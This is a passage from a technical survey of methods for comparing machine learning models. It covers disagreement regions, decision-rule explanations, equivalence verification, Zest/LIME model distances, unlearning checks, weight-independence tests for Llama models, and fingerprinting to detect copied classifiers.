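| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

For the toy models, Liu and colleagues could score all 100 million possible sequences. The true ratio was 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73, so the sampling worked well there. In the other pairs, each model gave a higher loss to almost every text from the other's set. At 100 tokens, GPT-2 medium had about 30 times as many texts in the range as GPT-2 small.

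The near-total disagreement is unsurprising. A text enters A's set because A gives it an unusually low loss, and any model that doesn't share A's peculiarities will tend to give it a higher one. Without a threshold, even a loss of 3.01 against 3.00 counts as a disagreement. The size of the differences is more informative. At 25 tokens, GPT-2 medium's loss was up to 3.95 higher than GPT-2 small's on the small model's texts, and GPT-2 small's was up to 2.55 higher on the medium model's texts.

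A model can assign high probability to text that nobody would write. One sample from GPT-2 small consists of variations on "Move place move place draw". On a scale from 0 ("completely bad") to 1 ("perfectly good"), people gave texts on which the two GPT-2 models clearly differed an average rating of only 0.56–0.58. Model-diff therefore measures something closer to volume than to probability, although within a much smaller space than that of all token sequences.

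Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a copy with a little random noise added to its weights. The original gave a lower loss to almost all of the copy's texts, a one-sided pattern that none of the other pairs showed. They suggest treating this pattern as a sign of plagiarism, but they tested it only on noisy copies of one model.

### Describing a region with rules

To describe a region, one can train a third model to predict where the first two conflict, and choose a type of model that people can read. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, use a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Their method, DeltaXplainer, has four steps:

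1. Combine the training data of both classifiers.
2. Run both on every example and label it 1 if they conflict and 0 if they agree.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels, with a minimum number of examples at the end of each branch.
4. Turn every branch that predicts a conflict into a rule.

In the loan example, the tree might produce the rule "income between $20,000 and $30,000 and debt between $10,000 and $20,000". The rule covers 80 of the 100 conflicts, so its recall, the share of conflicts it finds, is 80%. It also covers 45 of the 900 agreements (5%), so its precision, the share of covered applicants on whom the models conflict, is 80/125 = 64%. The models conflict on only 20 of the 875 applicants the rule doesn't cover, or 2.3%.

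The same rule would have much lower precision if conflicts were rarer. With 100 conflicts among 10,000 applicants, it would cover 80 conflicts (80%) and 495 agreements (5%), a precision of only 14%. Accuracy is a poor way to judge such rules, because this one would be correct for 94.85% of applicants, while always predicting "no conflict" would be correct for 99% of them.

Rida and colleagues' results show this problem. They trained one random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) on electricity market data and another on the same data plus an altered portion. When they abruptly shifted the values in that portion, an average of 7.5 rules found 82% of the conflicts between the forests, with 86% precision. When they added only slight noise, two rules found 25% of the conflicts with 52% precision, although the tree that produced the rules was 95% accurate. Removing the minimum branch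 size raised the share of conflicts found to only 39%, but it required about 60 rules and lowered precision.

The rules can still help identify a cause. Rida and colleagues shifted age, salary and education in artificial loan data, and DeltaXplainer produced four rules that together covered 6.4% of the examples. All four required a salary above about $170,000, and two required ages above 109. Ages that high come from the artificial shift, so the rules had picked out the altered data.

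#### Explaining a single conflict

When one model accepts an applicant and another refuses them, the applicant may only want to know the range in which the models disagree. Renard and colleagues' method, DIG, looks for such ranges between neighbouring training examples. It connects two examples if all models agree on each but give them different classes, or if the models disagree on at least one of them. It then repeatedly halves the line between the examples to find where disagreement begins and ends. If both models refuse an applicant with an income of $20,000 and accept one with $40,000, but one model starts accepting at $27,000 and the other at $31,000, DIG finds the interval between those two thresholds.

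Using training data keeps the search manageable, because the computation needed to explore the whole space grows exponentially with the number of features. But DIG can miss an isolated region where the models disagree if it is surrounded by examples that all models put in the same class, since DIG doesn't search the lines between those examples.

#### Growing two trees together

A tree trained on conflicts shows where two models differ, but not how each model makes its predictions there. One could instead train a separate tree to imitate each model and compare the two trees. But even similar models can produce trees that apply different tests in a different order, and listing every overlap between conflicting branches takes hundreds of rules.

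Haldar, Saha and colleagues, in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023), grow two decision trees together, one for each model. The trees use the same questions and separate only when one more question would perfectly sort at least one model's answers. Each pair of branches that overlap but end in different classes gives a rule describing a region of disagreement. For two classifiers of breast tumours, one rule covered cases where one measurement lay between 116.05 and 118.85 and another was below 0.1.

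Haldar and colleagues tested two pairs of models on each of 13 datasets of tables. On average, the joint trees needed 21 rules and the separate trees 337. Precision was about the same, but recall was 23% lower in relative terms. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Data | Share of conflicts | Joint trees: precision / recall / rules | Separate trees: precision / recall / rules |
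|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 20% | 96% / 88% / 18 | 96% / 88% / 70 |
| Bank marketing | 26% | 70% / 67% / 23 | 66% / 75% / 264 |
| Home-equity credit | 17% | 25% / 6% / 15 | 30% / 19% / 234 |
| Simulated waveforms | 11% | 10% / 2% / 9 | 17% / 32% / 725 |

In the last row, the joint trees did no better than chance, because the two models were no more likely to disagree on inputs the trees' rules covered than on other inputs.

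Haldar and colleagues also report that joint trees had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, an average of 90% higher than those of a single tree trained directly on conflicts. Much of this average comes from cases where both methods did badly, such as one where the joint trees scored 0.10 and the single tree scored 0.02. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The main advantage of joint trees is that they show a conflict in the context of both models' decisions.

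That context helped in an advertising case study, where developers had altered a model because it overestimated how many non-homeowners would respond to a campaign. The joint tree showed that the altered model predicted responses that the original had not among non-homeowners outside the ages of 25–34, so the correction had made the error worse for them.

Rules only help if people understand the features. A rule about income makes sense, but a rule such as "pixel 2,041 is brighter than 0.4" doesn't, and Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem. (Other methods state differences in prose or look for them in a model's internal concepts.)

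### Forecasting disagreement from one model's representation

Even without a readable description, researchers may be able to predict which inputs models will treat differently. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* for models that turn an image into a representation, a list of internal activations for use in other tasks. They mainly used CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; and a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

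Because the representations of different models are not directly comparable, Ma and colleagues compared which images are similar in each. For every image, they found the 50 most similar among 1.28 million reference images in each model's representation. They calculated the share of one model's 50 neighbours that it had in common with each of the other two models, and averaged the two shares. If CLIP has 20 neighbours in common with DINOv2 and 10 with the transformer, the agreement is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the first model's representation alone.

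On 100,000 new images, predicted agreement correlated with measured agreement at 0.71–0.75, depending on which model supplied the representation, so the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation. Other combinations of six models gave similar results. The correlation fell to 0.41–0.66 on nine other datasets and to 0.39 on images with heavy noise. The predictions are therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

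Some of this success could arise because the model supplying the representation also helps determine the agreement score. Ma and colleagues therefore used CLIP's representation to predict agreement among three other models. The correlation was 0.58, which suggests that some images are ambiguous for many models, not only for CLIP.

These forecasts concern whether models disagree about which images are similar, not whether they assign different labels. Two models can choose entirely different neighbours for a photograph of a dog and both classify it correctly. Low agreement is still somewhat associated with errors. In a sample of 10,000 images, classifiers built on the three main models were all correct for 68.3% of the images with an agreement of at least 0.40, but for 24.1% of those below 0.10. On nine other datasets, the rank correlation between predicted disagreement and the error of a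 CLIP-based classifier averaged only 0.21.

### Proving that two models agree

None of these methods can rule out a conflict that their samples missed, but formal verification can, within limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. If the models disagree somewhere in that region, a verifier can return a counterexample. It may also run out of time without an answer, which doesn't show that the models differ.

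*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) considers three kinds of equivalence between networks:

- ε-equivalence: their outputs differ by at most ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: they always choose the same class.
- Confidence-based equivalence: they choose the same class wherever the reference network is sufficiently confident.

Two networks are top-1 equivalent in a region if it contains no conflicts. Separately trained networks rarely have exactly the same decision boundary, so they usually fail this condition in any region that a boundary crosses. The confidence-based version avoids this problem by ignoring inputs near the reference network's boundary.

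Most verifiers calculate a range that contains each network's output. Comparing these ranges can be very imprecise. For inputs x between 0 and 1, suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x. Their outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 2.1, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 2.1. Differential verification tracks the difference itself, here 0.1x, and proves that it never exceeds 0.1. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, this approach proved ε-equivalence for larger regions and helped with confidence-based equivalence on two groups of test problems, but it slowed checks of top-1 equivalence.

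The approach is poorly suited to comparing architectures. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), it requires two networks with the same structure and different weights, because it follows the difference from layer to layer. For other pairs, one can give both networks the same input and verify them as a single combined network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this to prove that a model and a small part extracted from it give nearly the same score to the correct class for all inputs close to a given one.

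The problem is hard even for simple models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether a decision tree is equivalent to a group of trees is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Verifying neural networks is also NP-hard in general, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that recent tools are much faster and can handle larger networks.

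According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge to verify. This limit applies to verification in general, and equivalence checking has to handle two networks at once. The tests in *Revisiting Differential Verification* include handwritten-digit classifiers, which are tiny compared with current language models.

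A proof also covers only the region that the user specified. For example, a proof about all images that differ from one photograph by at most 1% in every pixel guarantees nothing about other photographs. Verifiers usually treat weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) questions whether such proofs hold for deployed networks. A proof about exact numbers could miss conflicts like those that *DiffChaser* found when only the software format changed.

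## Comparing weights when the architectures differ

Two groups of methods compare weights between models with different architectures. The first fits simple linear models to each model's outputs and compares the weights of those linear models, which requires only black-box access. The second looks for corresponding parts in the weights that the models learned in training, which requires white-box access to both models. Researchers call both "weight space", but similar linear models show that two models respond to inputs in a similar way, while corresponding learned weights suggest that one model inherited weights from the other, or that both inherited them from a common ancestor.

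### LIME: a linear model around one input

The linear models come from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, a technique for explaining single predictions. For an image, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many variations of the image, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Have the model score every variation.
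4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the visible patches, giving variations close to the original more influence on the fit.

The weight of a patch estimates how much the score rises when that patch is visible. In an example from XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a model classifies a photograph of a parrot with a confidence of 0.833. Greying out the patches that cover the parrot's head lowers the confidence to 0.648, while greying out less important parts hardly changes it.

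A simplified version with two patches, the head and the leaves behind it, shows how the fit works. Suppose the score for "parrot" is 0.9 with both patches visible, 0.8 with only the head, 0.3 with only the leaves and 0.2 with neither. The linear model is then

score = 0.2 + 0.6·head + 0.1·leaves,

where "head" and "leaves" are 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. This model relies mainly on the head. The weights belong to parts of the image, so the first weight refers to the head whatever kind of network produced the scores. Hidden units have no such fixed meaning.

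### From many local fits to one distance

*A Zest of LIME* turns these fits into a distance between two models. The method, called Zest, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference inputs, by default 128 training images.
2. Make 1,000 variations of each and query both models with them.
3. For each model, fit a linear model around every reference input.
4. Join the weights of all these linear models into one long vector per model, in the same order for both.
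5. Calculate the cosine distance between the two vectors.

Suppose there are only two reference images with two patches each, so every model gets a vector of four weights. If model A has (0.8, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5) and model B has (0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6), the cosine of the angle between them is 0.94/√(0.99 × 0.93) ≈ 0.98, and the distance is 0.02. Model C, with (−0.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1), is 1.11 from model A. A and B rely on the same patches to a similar degree, while C relies on patches that have little weight in A or count there as evidence against the class.

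Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors. A fourth model with (0.4, 0.05, −0.15, 0.25) would be at distance 0 from A, although every patch affects its scores only half as much. Jia et al.'s published code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, also offers three measures that depend on length: the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, their Euclidean distance, and the largest difference.

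A raw Zest distance is hard to interpret. The instructions for the code therefore recommend dividing it by a reference distance, the average over at least five pairs of models trained separately with the same two architectures and the same data. (Deciding whether the resulting ratio is low enough to suggest copying is a separate problem.)

Zest requires many queries, sending 128 × 1,000 = 128,000 variations to each model by default. The same number of queries on independent images could measure a disagreement of 12% to within about 0.2 percentage points. However, each model's vector of weights is reusable, so comparing a new model with a hundred old ones requires querying only the new one. Zest also requires scores. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) states that LIME is not applicable when a service returns only labels.

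### What a small Zest distance goes with

Jia et al. tested Zest on model stealing. They report that it detected stolen models with 100% accuracy using cosine distance, according to Li (2024) in *Recovering Utility in LDP Schemes by Training with Noiseˆ2*.

Li's own measurements show that a model can learn from another's answers and still be far from it. The thesis proposes a way to use a cloud model without revealing private data. The user adds noise to the images before sending them, then trains a small local model on the noisy images and the labels that come back. The cloud model was ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, and the local models were the smaller ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Li divided each Zest distance by the average for five pairs of models with the same two architectures, both trained on the cloud model's labelled training data:

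| Images | ResNet-18, least noise | ResNet-18, most noise | MobileNetV2, least noise | MobileNetV2, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.62 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 2.46 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 6.78 | 7.25 | 4.01 | 4.77 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.49 |

Every local model was farther from its teacher than the models in each reference pair were from each other. Li takes this as evidence that the procedure differs from model extraction. But the local models are still students, since they learned from the cloud model's labels. With the least noise, ResNet-18 reached 87.0% accuracy on new photographs, close to the cloud model's 88%. The reference pairs had an advantage because both models in a pair trained on the same images, whereas the students trained on different, noisy ones. Zest measures how similarly two models respond, and shared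 training data can increase that similarity more than teaching does.

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance, the ratio for MobileNetV2 on clothing was about 12 at the lowest noise level and about 5 million at a middle one, with a standard deviation of 8 million. Cosine distance can't grow like this because it never exceeds 2.

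#### Architecture still affects the distance

Zest can compare any two classifiers with the same inputs and outputs, but the distances it gives still depend on architecture. Severi and colleagues calculated the distances between 13 networks trained on CIFAR-10, including three DenseNets, three ResNets and four VGG networks, all convolutional. With cosine distance, nine of these ten were closest to a model from their own family, compared with about two expected by chance. When Severi and colleagues used the largest difference between weights instead, all three ResNets were closest to a DenseNet.

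The reference pairs must have the same two architectures as the models in question. If the reference pairs shared one architecture and the suspected copy had another, the copy would probably look too distant.

#### Adversarial inputs transfer better between close models

Severi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use Zest to choose a good substitute for a black-box target model. An attacker who has the substitute's weights can use its gradients to create adversarial inputs, then send them to the target in the hope that they cause errors there too. Such attacks often fail, and their success rate depends heavily on the substitute.

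For each of the 13 networks, Severi and colleagues altered the same 100 test images to fool it, then measured how often the altered images also fooled each of the others. With DenseNet-161 as the target, the correlation between the success rate and the cosine version of the Zest distance was −0.87, so images made to fool closer networks tended to fool it more often. The average correlation over all 13 targets was −0.59. The correlation was only −0.11 for MobileNetV2, and it was 0.03 for VGG-11 because images made to fool the other networks rarely fooled it. The values for single targets are imprecise because each is based on only 12 other networks.

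They also attacked a classifier that a commercial service had built automatically, and whose architecture and training settings they did not know. Closer substitutes again tended to be more effective.

This is useful evidence for Zest because the distance predicts something that Severi and colleagues measured separately, on different inputs. A connection is plausible, since the attack exploits how scores respond to changes in an image and LIME's weights describe that response. However, Severi and colleagues only compared versions of Zest with one another. Disagreement on ordinary images might predict the success of attacks just as well, with much less computation.

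### Does Zest keep the benefits of comparing weights?

*A Zest of LIME* presents the method as combining the wide applicability of comparing predictions with the benefits of comparing weights. According to the paper, comparing weights is useful because two models' predictions converge as their weights do.

Identical LIME weights offer no such guarantee. Suppose two models score an image with two patches for the class "parrot", and answer "parrot" if the score is above 0.5:

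| Visible patches | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Head and leaves | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Head only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Leaves only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If all four variations count equally, the best linear fit for both models is 0.1 + 0.4·head + 0.4·leaves, so their Zest distance on this image is zero. Yet they give different answers to two of the four variations, because model A needs both patches and model B needs only one. A linear model cannot represent this difference because it adds each patch's effect separately. Other reference images might reveal the difference, but this isn't guaranteed.

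Zest avoids the main weakness of raw weight distance. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways, for instance with their hidden units in a different order, get the same LIME weights if LIME uses the same variations for both, so their Zest distance is correctly zero.

Zest can also reveal differences that don't show up in hard predictions on the original images. Take the earlier parrot model, with weights of 0.6 for the head and 0.1 for the leaves, and another with 0.1 for the head and 0.6 for the leaves. Both score the full photograph 0.9, so comparing them only on that photograph finds no difference. Their Zest distance is 1 − 0.12/0.37 ≈ 0.68, because one relies on the bird and the other mostly on its surroundings. Comparing the two models' scores on the greyed-out variations would also have revealed this, without any linear fits. Zest is therefore best understood as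 a way to compare predictions on carefully designed probe inputs and summarise the results in terms of parts of the image.

### Unstable fits and the choice of reference inputs

A linear model may describe the original network badly. *GLIME*, which proposes a more stable variant of LIME, shows a sample image for which the fit has an R² near zero, meaning that the linear model accounts for almost none of the variation in the scores. One reason is that LIME's variations are far from the original image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they are about 0.7 times as far from it as a completely blank image is. Removing half of the patches should give about this distance, since √0.5 ≈ 0.71. LIME gives distant variations little influence, so when nearly all variations are distant, the fit has little information to use. LIME's penalty on large weights then dominates the fit, and the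 weights stabilize only after a very large number of samples.

The weights also change from one run to the next because the variations are random. This noise can produce a distance where there is no difference. If each run adds independent random errors to a vector, with a total length r times that of the true vector, two runs on the same model will be about

1 − 1/(1 + r²)

apart. With r = 0.4, this is 0.14. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, the cosine distance from each of the ten networks to its closest neighbour was 0.13 to 0.16, so noise of that size could hide the differences between families. Using the same variations for both models removes much of the problem. Running Zest twice on the same model, with new variations each time, shows how much noise to expect.

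With fewer reference inputs, Zest needs fewer queries but its distances are noisier. Severi and colleagues repeated their measurements with 64 and 32 reference images, which require 64,000 and 32,000 queries. The order of the distances was about the same with 64 images as with 128, but differed more with 32. Cosine distance remained useful for choosing a substitute. For DenseNet-161, its correlation with successful attacks was −0.87 with 128 images, −0.85 with 64 and −0.87 with 32. When the distance was the largest difference instead, the correlation weakened from −0.75 with 128 images to −0.59 with 64 and −0.39 with 32.

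Severi and colleagues consider Zest less sensitive to the choice of inputs than other comparisons of predictions. Their results show that fewer images can be enough, but they took all the images from the networks' training data, so they didn't test how much the kind of image matters.

### Checking whether a model has unlearned its data

Jia et al. also apply Zest to unlearning. The usual standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the data in question, and good unlearning should bring the original model close to it.

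Both models normally have the same architecture, so one could compare their weights directly. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained networks to recognise 105 celebrities, used several methods to make them forget one person, and repeated this for five people and ten training runs. The table compares the unlearned networks with retrained ones for four of the methods. The accuracy gap is how much more often, in percentage points, the unlearned network recognised the forgotten person than the retrained one did.

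| Unlearning method | ResNet-18: accuracy gap | ResNet-18: weight distance | Vision transformer: accuracy gap | Vision transformer: weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 29.2 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 105.3 |
| Learning from an incompetent teacher | 0.3 | 31.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| Impairing and repairing the network | 89.4 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Training on random labels | 0.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

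For ResNet-18, the weight distance was almost the same for a method that forgot the person completely as for one that hardly forgot, probably because separate training runs end so far apart that unlearning barely changes the distance. For the transformer, the distances varied more but ranked the methods incorrectly. The method with the smallest distance left a gap of 17.9 points, while fine-tuning had the largest distance and left almost no gap.

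A distance based on behaviour, such as Zest, avoids this problem but needs suitable reference inputs. Of 128 training images chosen at random, only about one would show any particular celebrity. Andreou and colleagues also tested removing a random 0.1% of the training images, and a random reference set would usually contain none of these. It therefore makes sense to include the forgotten data among the reference inputs and to report the distance on these images separately.

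Kasrelou's (2025) thesis uses LIME for a similar purpose but doesn't reduce the result to a distance. It examines how feature importance shifts after unlearning and treats the shift as local evidence of forgetting.

Neither approach proves that a provider has deleted anything. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that users can't verify unlearning by inspecting a model's parameters alone, so they prefer to verify the procedure itself.

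### Aligning hidden units

Comparing the models' own weights is easiest when the architectures are equal, but if the networks were trained separately, one first has to match their hidden units. For one layer, the comparison takes three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity of every unit in the first network with every unit in the second, using their incoming weights or their activations on the same inputs.
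2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Reorder the second network's units accordingly, moving their outgoing weights with them, and then calculate the Euclidean distance.

The second step is a standard problem called linear assignment. Pairing the most similar units first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose unit A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.7 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Starting with the most similar pair, A1 and B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.5. Efficient algorithms find the best pairing without trying every arrangement.

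When two layers differ in size, some units in the larger one have no counterpart in the smaller one. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear transformation to make models with different architectures comparable. Such a transformation gives the measurements the same length, but interpreting the result still requires a baseline for how similar unrelated models would be.

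### Testing whether weights are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two language models started from independent random weights. A fine-tuned model is not independent of the original, because it started from the original's weights. But two models trained separately on the same data count as independent, and a student that started from its own random weights and learned only from a teacher's outputs counts as independent of that teacher. Most disputes about copying involve a broader kind of dependence than these tests cover.

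#### Models with the same architecture

If the models have the same architecture, the test relies on the order of hidden units being arbitrary. It measures the Euclidean distance between the models' weights, then measures it again after shuffling the first model's hidden units, which doesn't change what that model computes. If the models are independent, the first model's original order is unrelated to the second model, so the original distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If one model came from the other, their units are still in corresponding positions, so shuffling increases the distance.

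Suppose the original distance is 40, and 99 random shuffles give distances between 55 and 60. If the models were independent, the original distance would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the smallest of the 100. This probability is the p-value, 0.01.

The p-value is exact if the first model's initialization and training treated all hidden units alike, as common training algorithms do. An algorithm that used a different learning rate for each unit would violate this condition. The second model can have been trained in any way, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting its maker. But a maker who copies the first model and then shuffles the hidden units can hide the relation.

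A p-value below 0.01 needs more than 99 shuffles, which is slow for large models. Zhu and colleagues therefore also pair the units by similarity and use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the pairing preserves their order. The correlation is 0.9 if units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, and −0.3 if they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. With thousands of units in each layer, a high correlation practically never arises by chance. The test combines the p-values of all layers into one.

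They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The table compares some of these models with Llama 2 7B. The second column gives the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. A higher number means the outputs differ more.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Output divergence (log) | p-value from shuffling | p-value from pairing weights | Related? |
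|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | No |
| Amber | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | No |
| CodeLlama 7B | −10.62 | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | Yes |
| Llemma 7B | −10.24 | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | Yes |

The two unrelated models are closer to Llama 2 in their outputs than its descendants CodeLlama and Llemma are. Further training changed both descendants a lot, and Llemma was trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Their origin can still be detected from their weights. The output distance and the weight test give opposite results here because the first measures how similarly the models behave, while the second tests whether they share an origin.

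Raw weight distance is less reliable than these p-values. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some related models were farther apart than unrelated ones. They suspect shuffling corrects for this by putting the distances on a common scale.

#### Models with different architectures

To compare models with different architectures, and to resist deliberate shuffling, Zhu and colleagues use a feature of many current language models. In each layer, a gated unit computes two numbers from the same input, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and multiplies them after applying an activation function to the gate. The formula for the whole block of units is

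f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where G and U contain the incoming weights, σ is the activation function, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D contains the outgoing weights. Anyone who reorders the rows of G must reorder the rows of U in the same way, or the wrong numbers will meet.

The test has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record the gate and up values of every unit.
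2. Pair the two models' units by their gate values.
3. Pair them again by their up values, ignoring the first pairing.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two pairings.

If the models are related, the gate values and the up values should give the same pairing of units. Suppose the gate values pair units 1 to 4 of one model with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the other. If the up values also give 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation between the two pairings is 1. If they give 2, 4, 3 and 1, it is −0.2. Two random pairings of four units would agree completely in one case out of 24, but for thousands of units the chance is negligible. Shuffling one model's units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the match. If one layer is wider, the test adds empty units to the narrower one.

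This test's p-values aren't guaranteed to be valid, because it rests on the conjecture that gate and up weights can't be reordered separately without changing the output, and because nobody can list every other way to disguise a model. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked its results on the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models. The values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. For all related pairs, the values were at most about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

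They also trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different initial weights and data order. The test result fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 after 18 billion. One low value among four may well be chance, and 0.03 is far from the results for related models. Still, 18 billion tokens is little training for a language model, so a longer run would be a useful check.

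The test also detected attempts to disguise a copy. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced one block of gated units at a time with a new block twice as wide. They started each new block from random weights and trained it to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still matched all 32 new blocks to the original model. The new blocks contained no copied weights, so closely imitating a single block's outputs is evidently enough to produce similar units. This doesn't show that the test would detect distillation of a whole model, where the student is trained only on the final outputs.

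Older models such as GPT-2 have no gated units. For these, Zhu and colleagues train a small gated network to imitate the block in each model, then compare the imitations. The test gave about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.48 for two unrelated models, an early GPT model and Llama 3.2 1B. Zest also replaces each model with an approximation of a common form, but it approximates the final output instead of an internal part.

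#### Finding the parts that two models share

Testing every layer of one model against every layer of another can show which parts one inherited from the other. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing layers and units. The larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 28, so there are 896 pairs to test. Zhu and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its test result was below 0.0001. If the results behave like p-values, unrelated layers would produce only about 0.09 false matches across all the pairs. The matches showed which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers probably came from. In the first layer, pruning had reduced one block from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the surviving units came from all over the original block.

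Weights can be compared even when only parts of the two networks have the same design. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines layers from Mistral 7B with layers of a different design. Zhu and colleagues compared individual weight matrices and found that the two models probably share some attention matrices and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

These results are strong evidence of shared weights, but they don't measure distance. A fine-tuned model that has barely changed and one that has trained on hundreds of billions of further tokens can both get a value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The test also doesn't show which model came first, or whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. It requires both sets of weights, so it can't be used on a model available only through an API. In that case, the evidence has to come from the model's outputs.

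## Deciding whether a classifier was copied

The owner of a classifier can usually only query a suspected copy, and even independent models agree on most inputs if they are accurate. A complete test therefore has five steps:

1. Choose probe inputs to which the owner's model responds in a distinctive way.
2. Run the suspect on them and calculate its similarity to the owner's model.
3. Do the same for many independent models.
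4. Use the independent models' scores, not the suspect's, to set the threshold above which a model counts as a copy.
5. Report how often the test flags independent models (the false-alarm rate) and how often it flags known copies (the detection rate). The detection rate should be separate for each way of copying.

The probe inputs and the responses of the owner's model together form a fingerprint. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts fingerprints with watermarks, which an owner trains into the model. A fingerprint leaves the model unchanged, so an owner can make one for a model already in use.

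The third step depends on which models count as independent. Sun and colleagues require a difference in at least one of four things: initial weights, training settings, architecture or training data. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) is stricter and requires training from scratch without any access to the owner's model. The dataset inference method checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's training data differently from other data. It counts a model trained on the owner's data as stolen, even if the model's maker never used the owner's model. *Holmes* (2025) reports that dataset inference can also flag independent models whose training data merely resembled the owner's. An owner should therefore first decide whether the complaint is about the model or the data.

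### ModelDiff: comparing models with different answers

A copier may adapt a stolen model to a new task. If the original distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object and the copy distinguishes 120 breeds of dog, their answers have no common list of classes, and counting conflicting predictions is impossible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, avoid this problem by comparing each model's outputs only with its own outputs for other inputs. (Despite the similar name, ModelDiff is unrelated to Model-diff, which samples texts from language models.) The method works as follows:

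1. Take a set of ordinary images.
2. Make an adversarial partner for each image by changing it slightly, so that the output of the owner's model changes as much as possible. The partners should also produce outputs that differ from one another.
3. Run a model on both images of each pair and calculate the cosine distance between its two outputs.
4. List these distances in a fixed order. The list is the model's decision distance vector.
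5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two models.

The vector has one entry per pair of images, however many classes the model has. Suppose there are three pairs, and the owner's model has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). Its output changes strongly between the images in the first and third pairs, and hardly at all in the second. A suspect model with (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) reacts in nearly the same way, and the cosine similarity is 0.99. An unrelated model with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) reacts mainly to the second pair, and its similarity to the owner's model is only 0.30.

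Li and colleagues expect this to work because fine-tuning and compression adjust a model's decision boundary without replacing it. The adversarial images are near the boundary of the owner's model, so a copy that keeps this boundary should give similar outputs for them. Ordinary images alone are less useful, since any two competent classifiers will treat two photographs of cats alike. When the method used only ordinary or only adversarial images, it lost 39% of its correct results in one case and 14% in the other.

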